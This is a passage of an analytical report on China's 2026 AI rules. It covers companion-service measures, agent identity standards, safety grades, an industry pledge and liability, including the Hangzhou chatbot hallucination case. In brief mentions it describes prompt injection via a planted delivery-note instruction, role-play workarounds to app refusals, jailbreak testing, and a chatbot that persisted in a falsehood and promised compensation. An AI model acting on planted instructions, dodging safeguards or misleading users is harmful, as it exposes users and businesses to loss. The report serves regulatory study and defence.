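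According to speakers at the seminar, American and European authorities have been less willing to allow such refusals. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser contains a shopping assistant, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against the assistant. Liang Chenying, who teaches at a police college in Shanghai, said the court treated the user as the visitor to Amazon's servers and the assistant as the user's tool. The court was interpreting a criminal statute on computer intrusion, so its decision doesn't give agents a general right to access platforms. The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to give competitors equal access to any service they open to their own assistant. Mei cited an interim order that required Meta to readmit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp.

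China has laws that could serve the same purpose. Zhai thought a dominant platform that shut out agents without good reason might violate the Anti-Monopoly Law or the Anti-Unfair Competition Law's ban on malicious incompatibility. A ministry notice cannot override either statute, so a developer's refusal can still be challenged. But Jiang pointed out that dominance is hard to prove in China, and the notice lets a platform argue credibly that it merely declined to sign.

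The security argument is strong for payments, password changes and messages sent in someone's name. It is much weaker for reading a menu or comparing train times, where the worst likely result is a wrong answer. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, proposed dividing tasks along these lines. Agents would handle routine, low-risk errands, and users would carry out or separately confirm anything that disposed of property or affected legal status. Agent companies would keep complete logs. The declaration, as People's Daily describes it, records only whether the developer agrees. One that distinguished between these kinds of task would protect customers almost as well as a full veto and leave platforms less room to exclude competitors.

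For now, access depends largely on what the companies negotiate. Alipay's owner Ant and ByteDance's Douyin joined Tencent and Alibaba in November's self-discipline pledge, which calls for lowering the barriers between agents "in an orderly way".

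## Rules for companion and other human-like AI services

China's rules for AI companions concern the user's state of mind, while its rules for agent phones cover what an agent may do with apps, accounts and money. Since 15 July 2026, the Interim Measures on human-like interactive services have required companies that offer the public in mainland China an AI friend, partner or confidant to look for signs of despair or dependence in users and respond to them. The Measures are a departmental rule with its own fines. They describe monitoring, warning and response in much more detail than the May Opinions on agents, but they mostly require companies to monitor the user.

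Emotional dependence is the main risk the rules address. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, said children and older adults were especially prone to becoming attached to AI because it is always available, patient and compliant.

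### From the draft to the final text

The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final text followed on 10 April. A comparison of the draft, which Huanqiu reprinted, with City-Yuwa's translation of the final text shows changes in both directions:

| Matter | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only sustained emotional interaction (Art. 2) |
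| User states a plan for suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes with suitable help and makes the same contact; no human takeover (Art. 13) |
| Emergency contact or guardian's details | Required for minors and older users | Required for users in general (Art. 12) |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours (Art. 18) |
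| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; consent for other human-like services under 14 (Art. 14) |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help (Art. 15) |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
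| Major safety hazard | Restrict the user's service, keep records, report to the authorities | If the service itself is at fault, restrict it and keep records (Art. 24) |
| Fines set by the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

The most important change is the removal of the human takeover requirement. The draft would have required providers to keep people on duty at all hours to talk to anyone in danger. That would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, which may be why the requirement was dropped. The final text still requires intervention, but software can do most of it.

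### When an agent counts as a companion

Article 2 covers services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are outside the measures as long as they involve no such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that services for a company's internal use are probably outside them too, and that the text does not address foreign providers.

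Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, argued that the rules cover a service if its core function is meant to build and maintain an emotional relationship. A friendly voice alone does not meet that test. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who worked on one of the draft AI laws, considers "sustained" the decisive word. In Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), she warned that a tool would break the rules if its provider quietly added "emotional memory", turning it into a companion.

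The phone assistant that ordered the nurse's noodles in Nanjing is therefore outside the measures, even if it jokes with her. If an update lets it play a boyfriend who remembers her quarrels with her mother and asks about them every evening, the provider has added a companion function, and Article 22 requires a safety assessment. The noodle orders remain subject to the ordinary rules on payments, data and app access. The measures do not make clear whether the companion duties apply to the whole assistant or only to the new function.

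A general assistant can also become a companion without any update if a user starts confiding in it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* gives the example of a writing assistant that turns into a confidant. A provider that never designed its product for emotional support can argue that Article 2 does not apply. It would then have no duty under these measures to call anyone in a crisis, even though the user might be as dependent on the assistant as on a companion app.

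The word "agent" (智能体) adds to the confusion because in Chinese chat apps it often means a character with a chosen name, voice and personality, which may be unable to carry out any task. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its service for such characters on 30 June, and Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. A person who works on AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that the new rules called for fresh safety assessments, and that the companies had withdrawn the feature before completing them. Zhang Linghan also cited the difficulty of checking so many user-made characters.

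After the closures, these companies still offered agents that perform tasks. ByteDance moved the regulated activity out of Doubao, its general assistant, by directing users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. According to Just Security, some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives or partners with about ten days' notice.

### Monitoring, reminders and the right to leave

Article 10 makes the provider responsible for safety during deployment, operation, upgrades and closure. The provider must monitor the service, assess risks, correct systematic errors, deal with incidents and keep network logs. It must also be able to warn of excessive dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries. The service's goals may not include replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction. Article 8 also prohibits excessively flattering or complying with users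 in ways that induce dependence and damage their real relationships.

Under Article 18, if a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must show the user a pop-up or similarly prominent notice that AI generates the replies. It must also give every user a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins wrongly lists the two-hour reminder among the measures for users who seem dependent. A person who talks to a companion from 8 p.m. until just after midnight should get two time reminders even if they show no signs of dependence.

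Under Article 19, when a user asks to exit by button, voice command or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not use further conversation to hold the user back. A character that answered "Please don't leave me alone tonight" and kept talking would violate this rule. The draft applied the duty only to "emotional companionship services", a term it did not define (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but the final text applies it to every human-like service.

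For minors, Article 14 requires a special mode with reality reminders and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. The provider must take effective steps to identify minors, switch them to this mode and offer a way to appeal mistakes. The ban on virtual partners and relatives applies to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent.

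The final rules protect older people less than the draft would have. A company may now sell a widower a character that imitates his late wife, which the draft would have prohibited, although the general ban on inducing dependence still applies. Under Article 13, a provider that discovers a user is suffering or has suffered a major financial loss must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, as it must when a user threatens self-harm. The provider should therefore respond if the widower tells the character that he is sending his savings to a stranger.

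Article 22 requires a provider to assess the service's safety and submit a report to the provincial cyberspace office in any of these cases:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such a function;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there are safety risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
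- the authorities specify another case or ask for an assessment.

Small apps are not exempt, because launching one requires an assessment. Under Article 23, the assessment report must cover how the provider identifies and handles crises, how long people use the service, and users' ages. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate item, even though it is the main reason for the rules. Provincial offices review the reports every year and may inspect a provider on site. App stores must check the assessment and filing before they list an app.

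### A user who reveals a plan for self-harm

Suppose a 31-year-old warehouse clerk in Shenyang has talked to a companion character called Lin every night for four months. When he registered, he gave his age and named his sister as his emergency contact, as Article 12 requires.

In the third month, his messages become hopeless. If the provider detects extreme emotions, it must promptly generate messages that calm him and encourage him to seek help. Lin might suggest that he talk to his sister or a doctor. If he also seems dependent on the conversations, the provider must prominently remind him that Lin is an AI service. These duties do not yet require the provider to contact anyone.

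One night at 23:40 he writes that he intends to kill himself before morning. Because he has said so explicitly, the provider must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact his sister. It could display a crisis hotline, end the role-play and offer a conversation with a trained person. The measures do not require any of these specific steps, set a time limit in minutes, or mention the police or an ambulance. A careful provider would still have a plan for reaching emergency services, because his sister may be asleep.

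If he types "exit", Article 19 requires the provider to end the conversation, but the provider must still contact his sister. The two articles can conflict in practice, since a few more minutes of conversation might keep him safe, but the text contains no exception for a crisis.

The provider must keep network logs and explain in its next assessment how it handles such situations. No article requires a record of the individual case, but it would be sensible to note the message that raised the alarm, the replies, the time of each call, who answered and what happened next. Under the final text, the provider need not report the clerk's case to the authorities. If an investigation finds a serious fault in the service itself, such as missing every threat written in dialect, the provider must restrict or suspend the service and keep records of that as well.

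The case would be harder if he had written only that he would not need his winter coat this year. Article 13 requires contact when the user makes the danger clear, and this sentence might mean that he is moving south. Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest part of applying the measures was the unclear threshold for intervention, because there is no numerical standard for dependence or for emotions that need a person's attention. If the threshold is too low, providers would make calls over harmless messages such as quoted song lyrics, but raising it too far would miss people who speak indirectly.

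Age is also a crude guide to who needs help. The clerk, for example, belongs to no protected group until his crisis begins. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticised the measures for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups and proposed adding a person's mental condition, but this would require providers to know even more about their users' health.

### Reading intimate conversations

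To find the clerk's message, the provider has to examine his conversations, and probably everyone else's. Article 13 requires it to identify risks "on the premise" of protecting privacy and personal information, but does not explain how to do both. The draft had a similar condition.

The main safeguards are in Article 16, which requires providers to protect conversations with measures such as encryption and access controls, and to let users copy and delete them. Providers may not give conversations to third parties unless a law provides for it or the person concerned clearly agrees. They normally need separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. These provisions limit who sees the data and what else the company does with it, but they do not limit how much the company may scan.

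The objection is therefore justified, though scanning adds less intrusion than it may seem to. A cloud-based companion already processes every message to answer it. The additional harm comes when the provider labels a user as suicidal, keeps that label for years, or lets staff read months of conversation. Software could check messages as they arrive, discard results that show no danger, and alert a person only to the most serious ones. Zhang Li, a civil-law professor, recommended in Legal Daily (2026) that companion robots process data on the device where possible and keep nonessential collection off by default.

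Contacting a relative creates a separate privacy problem. The clerk's sister needs to know that he may be in immediate danger, but not what he said to Lin over four months. Sending her only the warning would satisfy Article 13 and stay within the limits in Article 16. Some emergency contacts, such as a violent husband, may be the cause of the distress, and the measures offer no alternative in that case. Users who fear that the service will contact someone may stop confiding in it, which would make the most serious cases harder to find.

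Monitoring can also be intrusive without being accurate. Just after the measures took effect, Beijing Daily (2026) reported that Maoxiang had shown a user a warning about minors after phrases such as "growing taller" and "I'm 170 cm this year". The app had searched the conversation for signs that the user was a child, but it had not established the user's age. The user could close the warning and carry on, so it would not have stopped a child from continuing.

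### How well providers comply

The day before the measures took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily tested the minors' modes of ten companion apps. None fully prevented intimate role-play, and only two had a way to verify age. In several apps, a tester could get round a refusal by writing into the plot that the two characters were already in love. When the tester expressed extreme distress, only Zhumengdao showed a crisis hotline. Seven apps gave no reminder about time. These were not yet breaches, but the apps still had much to fix.

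Some providers changed quickly. According to Beijing Daily, MoMood now required adults to give their real name and an emergency contact, and Maoxiang and Zhumengdao had added the two-hour reminder. Zhumengdao also limited minors to 40 minutes a day. But new users of Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and a third large app, Xingye, could start without first proving who they were.

Other weaknesses were part of the product's design. Beijing Daily found AI labels in grey-white type that was hard to see against the background, and the number Xingye gave for reporting harmful content was out of service. After ten exchanges between a user and a new character, Xingye offered to let the user read the character's newly recorded secrets for about 4 yuan. Such offers give the provider a financial reason to deepen the attachment that Article 10 requires it to warn about. Yao Rong, an education professor, told People's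 Daily that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has met its duty, because regulators must also examine whether the design encourages continued use and dependence.

A month after the measures took effect, Beijing News (2026) described a pupil in the last year of middle school who had three adult accounts and one for minors on the same companion app. The adult accounts offered mostly romantic plots and had no time limit. Real-name checks make it harder for children to open adult accounts, but a child can still borrow a parent's identity card.

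After press reports in May, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn from app stores, and on 20 July the CAC described a campaign against AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 30 allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct a breach, and up to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. Xingye and its overseas version earned 18.75 million US dollars in the first nine months of 2025, so an order to stop the service or removal from app stores threatens a company of that size much more than the fine does.

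The published tests mainly cover children's access, labels and reminders, which a journalist can check in an afternoon. None tested whether a service calls an emergency contact when an adult user is in crisis, so it is still unknown whether the contact would receive that call, or how soon.

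## Agent identity standards, safety grades and the industry pledge

The rules on agent phones and companion services depend on a known company that regulators can hold responsible. When agents from two companies do business over the internet, each company may not know who runs the other agent. In 2026, Chinese standards bodies published a scheme that gives each agent an identity that others can check. A guide that grades assistant agents by safety and an industry pledge on agents in general also appeared that year. None of these texts is binding, but officials plan to make part of the identity scheme mandatory.

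### Seven documents on connecting agents

The identity scheme belongs to a series called *Artificial Intelligence – Agent Interconnection*, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. It has seven parts:

| Number | Subject | What it sets out |
|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185.1 | General architecture | The parties involved and their functions |
| GB/Z 185.2 | Identity code | The code's format, allocation and management |
| GB/Z 185.3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
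| GB/Z 185.4 | Agent description | How an agent's abilities are listed, published and changed |
| GB/Z 185.5 | Agent discovery | How one agent finds another |
| GB/Z 185.6 | Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, in groups, or a mixture |
| GB/Z 185.7 | Tool invocation | How an agent calls outside tools, and in what data format |

A catalogue entry for *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the identity-code part of the agent interconnection series to 22 May 2026. The press reported the series on 9 June, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented it at a press conference on 26 June. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counted eight documents, but the regulator's list has seven.

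GB/Z marks a "guiding technical document", which is weaker than even a recommended standard (GB/T). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that SAC issues such documents first in fast-moving fields to build agreement quickly. The unified identity framework is open to all agents, but none has to join it. English headlines can suggest otherwise, and Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, described the framework as being "for all AI agents".

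The series introduces a Chinese protocol, the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). A protocol sets the format and order of messages so that programs from different companies can communicate. Two foreign protocols already have related uses. MCP connects models to tools, and A2A lets agents pass tasks to one another. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), neither is generally accepted or fully meets the industry's needs.

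Trials of AIP began before the series appeared. In December 2025 Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and the software company Inspur were among the first organisations approved to test it. The May 2026 Opinions on agents called for wider use of the protocol. Daily News' *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, a short summary without references, describes a later pilot with 18 organisations, including Meituan, Didi and Lenovo. It also describes an open-source version of the protocol, AIP 2.1, that handles payment as well.

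### How one agent finds and checks another

Suppose a seafood exporter in Dalian has to send two tonnes of frozen scallops to Beijing by Friday. Its agent has to find a refrigerated truck. A freight company in Shenyang has an agent that quotes prices and takes bookings. Under the scheme that MIIT describes, their exchange would run roughly as follows:

1. Before any business takes place, each company registers its agent with an identity registration provider. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account, allocates a code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues a credential, a digital proof that others can check.
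2. The freight company publishes a description of what its agent can do, such as quoting for and booking refrigerated trucks in north-east China.
3. The exporter's agent sends its need to a discovery service, which returns the freight agent's description.
4. The two agents authenticate each other. If either credential turns out to be false or revoked, the exchange ends here.
5. The freight agent decides what the other may do. It lets the exporter's agent ask for prices and book a truck but not see other customers' routes.
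6. The agents agree on 4,800 yuan and a temperature of −18°C.
7. The freight agent calls its company's dispatch software to reserve a truck, then returns the booking to the exporter.

The architecture assigns these jobs to five domains. The user domain starts the task and receives the result, and the agent domain contains the two agents. The other three handle identity; discovery and messages; and access to tools. Because these domains are separate, the freight company can replace its dispatch software without registering a new identity, but the exporter relies on at least two outside services, one for identity and one for discovery. A fault in either could stop the booking.

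The scheme records the agent's code, the state of its credential and the abilities its owner has declared. 赵 (2026) reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* that the series also establishes "full-process" tracing. MIIT explains that this tracing is based on the unique code but does not list what the two sides must log about a particular exchange. SESEC reports that standards for auditing agents are still to come, and it is unclear whether they will be mandatory. For now, the exporter would be wise to keep its own record of the freight agent's code, the request, the agreed terms and the name of the employee who approved the price.

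### What an identity proves

The truck reaches Beijing on time, but it arrives at 4°C and the scallops have thawed, because the freight agent entered "chilled" instead of "frozen". The identity scheme helps the exporter because it can show which agent accepted the order and which company registered that agent. The freight company cannot easily blame an impostor, and investigators know whose records to ask for.

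The scheme did not prevent the mistake because authentication confirms only that an agent holds a valid credential, and an agent that confuses two temperatures can still hold one. A hijacked agent also passes the check. If an instruction planted in a delivery note had sent the truck to a thief's warehouse, every message would still have carried the right code. The description also does not guarantee that an agent can do what its owner declares, since MIIT's explanation does not require the registration provider to test this.

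In an interview with Science and Technology Daily about connected agents, a cybersecurity executive at Siemens listed several questions, starting with verified identity. The others were what the task is for, what the agent is permitted to do, who is responsible, who supervises, and where a problem goes when the agent cannot resolve it. The identity code answers the first question and helps establish who is responsible. The exporter has to settle the rest in its contract and its own software.

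The rule is one code for one agent, but the published explanation does not define what counts as one agent. A phone assistant may run on 20 million phones. If all the copies share a code, the code identifies the manufacturer but not the phone that sent a fraudulent order. If each copy has its own code, the registry must manage 20 million entries for a single product and will reveal far more about individual users.

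The scheme could be more useful in an emergency, because the registration provider can update, lock, unlock or cancel an account. If the freight agent began accepting bookings for trucks that did not exist, the provider could lock its account, and within minutes other agents would refuse to deal with it. Officials had no comparable tool during the OpenClaw episode. But a lock would not stop an agent from deleting files on its owner's computer or clicking through ordinary websites, because neither requires a credential. MIIT's explanation does not specify who may order a lock, or how a company could contest one that ruined its business.

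All this works only if many agents have codes. CCTV News reported that at a July meeting in Beijing, organisers issued the first batch of more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. The May Opinions call for exploring a registration platform that would manage identities, help agents find one another and, in Coinlive's translation, let people look up who developed an agent and how it was deployed. No such national platform was in general use by November. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, said then that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical verification and that a publicly credible organisation would have to provide the common identity services.

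Days after SAC presented the series in the summer, MIIT adviser Han Xia told a conference that identifiers and protocols for agents had not yet been unified, according to Yicai. That was a fair description, because publishing a common format doesn't oblige companies to abandon the ones they already use.

### Five levels for assistant agents

Buyers who want to know how well an agent is protected need a different kind of document. On 10 June 2026 Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, published a guide to grading the safety of assistant agents, which it had edited with CAICT and other bodies. Xinhuanet's account of the guide describes five levels:

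| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Minimum compliance and basic security |
| L2 | Advanced | Stronger controls and audits, enough for ordinary risks |
| L3 | Autonomous | Protection over the whole life cycle, against medium- and high-level attacks |
| L4 | Collaborative | Protection when several agents, devices, systems or organisations work together |
| L5 | Self-governing | Layered defences and traceable audits, against long and well-resourced intrusions |

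The guide grades how well an agent is protected, though the level names "autonomous" and "self-governing" misleadingly suggest degrees of freedom, as in the levels for self-driving cars. An L5 agent is the best protected, but that does not mean people can leave it unsupervised. The scale also runs opposite to the official risk grading in Framework 3.0, where a high grade means greater danger. A hospital should therefore want a high-risk agent to have a high L-number.

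The levels differ in the situations they cover as well as in strength. The Dalian exporter's agent deals with another company's agent, and L4 is the first level written for that situation. An L3 product might resist attacks well and still have no safeguards for dealings between agents.

The guide follows an agent's work through seven links: input, perception, decision, memory, tools, execution and cooperation. For five of them, Xinhuanet gives specific requirements:

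- **Input:** defend against planted instructions and against images or sounds altered to deceive the model.
- **Memory:** keep sessions separate, encrypt what the agent stores and prevent tampering.
- **Tools:** send every call through a gateway and allow the agent only the permissions it needs.
- **Execution:** run the agent in an isolated environment and have a person review dangerous operations.
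- **Cooperation:** authenticate other agents and monitor how a group of them behaves.

This approach suits agents better than older standards that mainly cover a model's answers. If the exporter's agent read a forged invoice containing a hidden instruction, the input check might miss the instruction, but the tool gateway could still block a payment to an unknown account.

Agents in government, finance and health care must meet additional requirements. A government assistant must keep data inside the agency's own systems and use the agency's unified login, and its output must pass an ideological security review and a human check. The ideological review protects the state from unwelcome statements but does little for a citizen harmed by the agent's mistakes, such as a lost permit application. In finance, a person must review every operation that moves money, and the provider must be able to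 trace each transaction from start to finish. In health care, the agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor's, and patients' data must be strictly isolated.

The guide's methods for testing a level include document review, configuration checks, penetration testing and business-process tests. For the exporter's agent, testers would read its list of permissions, check whether the installed software matches the list, and try to hijack the agent with a doctored delivery note. They would also give it an order with two conflicting temperatures, the only one of these tests likely to have prevented the loss of the scallops.

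Xinhuanet does not name a body that certifies the grade. It plans to help build an evaluation system with other institutions, so a company that advertises L3 today may have graded itself. A careful buyer would ask who ran the tests, which version they tested, and whether the supplier has changed the model since.

Xinhuanet also has an interest in the outcome. In its announcement, it recommends that assistants draw on an authoritative "trusted knowledge base" and presents the news agency's own archive as a suitable one. Vetted text may reduce false answers about government policy, but it does not stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier. A neutral grading scheme should not give an agent credit for using one publisher's product.

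### TC260 standards and a benchmark for models

The interconnection series mostly concerns how agents connect with each other, while TC260 covers more of how to secure them. Apart from Framework 3.0 and its appendix on agents, the most relevant TC260 document for a public service is GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on basic security for generative AI. It applies to an agent that generates content for the public, though it was designed for systems that answer questions. SESEC reports that TC260 is also preparing a standard for assessing the maturity of companies' AI work. Such an assessment could show whether a freight company manages its AI competently, but it would provide little information about any particular agent.

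More standards will follow, as China's market regulator and MIIT are running a programme of 146 national AI standards, including safety standards for finance, education, health and emergency management. The safety standards could eventually set the sector-specific limits that the May Opinions left open.

MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which had warned factories about OpenClaw in March, began work in July on a common benchmark for the models inside agents. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was still recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark is to measure content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

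The test will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the risk list in GB/T 45654-2025. That list deals mainly with what a model writes, such as unlawful or discriminatory content. If the centre has adopted it, the test will be better suited to chatbots than to agents.

The methods could work for both. They combine stress tests and human oversight with fuzzing, in which software feeds a system masses of unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Testers also look for invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A model that resists jailbreaks helps make an agent safer. But the freight company's agent consists of a model, its permissions and its dispatch software, and the scallops thawed because of an error in passing information between these parts, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

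### The November convention

On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, twenty organisations published the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists most of the founders. They include CAICT; the large platforms Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin and Baidu; the phone makers Huawei, Honor, Oppo and Xiaomi; and the security companies Sangfor, Qi An Xin and 360. The convention carries out the May Opinions' call for industry self-discipline.

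It contains eight commitments, which China.com summarises close to the original wording:

| Commitment | Main content |
|---|---|
| Trust | Layered identities that others can verify |
| Infrastructure | Shared systems that make it cheaper for agents to find and reach each other |
| Interoperability | Open functions and matching interfaces, within the law |
| Security | Risk assessment and reliable sources for models, plugins and skills |
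| Governance | Legal rules translated into a form that agents can follow |
| Users' rights | The right to know, to choose and to keep final control; protection for vulnerable groups |
| Industrial use | Agents built into existing production systems |
| Wider access | Open-source common technology |

The security commitment is the closest the industry has come to the leadership's formula of monitoring, warning and response. According to Science and Technology Daily, it calls for monitoring agents in operation, controlling their behaviour and using a "circuit breaker" that automatically halts an agent when it behaves abnormally. The signatories also promise to share information about risks and respond to them jointly. For example, if 360 discovered a malicious plugin, it could warn Tencent and Xiaomi before their customers installed it. The reported text sets no deadline for sharing warnings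 and does not specify what should trip the circuit breaker.

The founders promise to lead by example and accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. Accounts of the convention mention no inspector, audit, complaints procedure or penalty. Public supervision would be difficult because outsiders cannot see whether Alibaba, for example, monitors its agents properly or merely has a policy of doing so. The detailed account of good practice that Tencent's Zhu Dianjun gave Science and Technology Daily comes from a company supposed to be held to account under the convention. He said Tencent can monitor and halt its agents, blocks dangerous operations automatically and logs every tool call.

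Tianyancha, a business-data company, acknowledged in a commentary that the text is not binding and proposed three tests of whether it works: whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep the key records when agents work together, and whether someone can locate and stop a failure. Users can answer the first question themselves, but answering the other two requires access to a company's systems or evidence from an accident.

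This was the second such pledge in four months. In July, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, signed a convention on protecting personal information in agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The second pledge would have been more convincing if results under the first had been published.

### How voluntary rules gain force

Companies have a good commercial reason to adopt a common protocol such as AIP, which becomes more useful to the Dalian exporter as more freight companies join, and to freight companies as more exporters join. They have less commercial reason to add human review or a circuit breaker, because these cost money and slow the work, while many of the benefits go to customers who cannot tell whether a company has them. Voluntary standards are therefore likely to do more to connect agents than to make them safe.

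Large buyers can change that calculation. Suppose a hospital in Hefei sets three conditions in its tender for an assistant: a registered identity code, an L3 test report from an outside laboratory, and the right to cancel if the supplier changes the model without notice. These terms would bind the winning supplier, and the hospital could refuse payment or claim damages if the report was false. State hospitals, banks and government offices buy enough software for such clauses to also influence products that private companies use. But the clauses depend on reliable testing, and until there is an accepted certifier, each buyer has to decide which laboratory to trust.

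The identity scheme is formally just guidance, but device approval has already given it some force. The November notice on agent phones calls for such an identity code, so a manufacturer that needs a permit has a strong reason to follow the scheme.

The remaining route is to change the documents' legal status. SAC plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them and reported enough experience, but it has set no date. Making them mandatory early would prevent companies from each adopting their own codes, which investigators could not match. It could also tie companies to a design that is still changing, and registration costs would burden small developers more than Huawei.

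SAC's plan would make the identity code compulsory, but not any of the five safety levels. SAC has not yet announced which agents would need a code, and SESEC warns European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need one. A sensible compromise would begin with agents that pay, sign contracts or act for the public, and leave out a home assistant that only sorts its owner's photographs.

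## Liability and enforcement when an agent causes harm

An identity code can show whose agent entered the wrong temperature for the Dalian exporter's scallops, but not who has to pay for them. If the two companies cannot agree, a civil court will decide. China has no statute on liability for AI, so judges apply the Civil Code and other general laws. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of national guidance for judges on disputes involving AI.

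The guidance is an opinion, a policy document for judges. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it creates no new law but carries significant practical authority. The court could have issued a formal judicial interpretation instead. *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (Supreme People’s Court Monitor, 2026) explains that such interpretations are slow to draft and meant to last for a long time. The drafters consulted local courts, government departments, scholars and industry, but not the general public, so most users of AI companies' products had no say in the drafting.

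### Fault as the general rule

Under Article 3 of the opinion, someone who causes harm through AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a law sets a stricter standard. Fault means causing harm deliberately or breaching the duty of care, which is the level of care the situation required. A provider can test payments before launch and repair faults that customers report, even though it can't promise that its agent will never make a mistake.

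Chinese law has three standards of liability, which differ in what the victim has to prove:

| Standard | What happens in court | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | The victim must prove that the defendant was careless | Most harm from AI software |
| Presumed fault | The defendant must prove that it was not at fault | Harm from the handling of personal information |
| No fault needed | The victim must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness | Claims against the producer of a defective product |

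The rule on personal information comes from Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Courts cannot extend presumed fault to other AI cases on their own, because Article 3 of the opinion leaves such exceptions to legislation. According to People's Daily, the official reason for making ordinary fault the default is that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation.

To judge fault, courts consider how and where someone used the AI, its autonomy and transparency, and how much harm it could do. They also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the result.

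Article 3 doesn't specify whether greater autonomy counts against the companies or the user. Speaking about copyright at the press conference, Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that responsibility should match control and the duty of care, Beijing News reported. If courts apply the same idea to agents, greater autonomy will usually increase the duty of developers and providers relative to users, because a user who doesn't approve each step has less chance to stop a mistake and depends more on the company's safeguards. But a court could count it against a user if they switched off those safeguards to get more autonomy.

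Liability also depends on the field of use. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wrote in Legal Daily that medical and financial services must take greater care, but that the victim must still prove fault. Under the opinion, judges should also distinguish general models from specialised ones. A company that sells an agent for paying hospital bills can foresee a wrong payment much more easily than the laboratory that trained the agent's general model.

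### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A court in Hangzhou had already applied the fault rule to an AI system's false promise. 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang, reported that on 29 June 2025 a user asked a general chat app about applying to a university. The app gave false information about a campus and, when the user objected, insisted the campus existed. It then offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer proved wrong.

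The user showed the app the university's own admissions information. The app produced a reply that acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the app. The company argued that the promise was not a declaration of the company's intention, that it had taken sufficient care, and that the user had suffered no actual loss.

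The court dismissed the claim. An AI system has no legal personality, so it could not make a binding promise of its own. It was also not the company's messenger, representative or agent in the legal sense of a person authorised to act for another. The court could not treat the promise as the company's own either.

The court then considered whether the company was liable for the false information. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), it applied the ordinary fault rule and examined whether the company strictly reviewed illegal content, clearly warned users of the technology's limits, and took practical steps to improve accuracy. The company met all three requirements. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that it had used technical measures common in the industry.

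CTILS dates the judgment to December 2025, while Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

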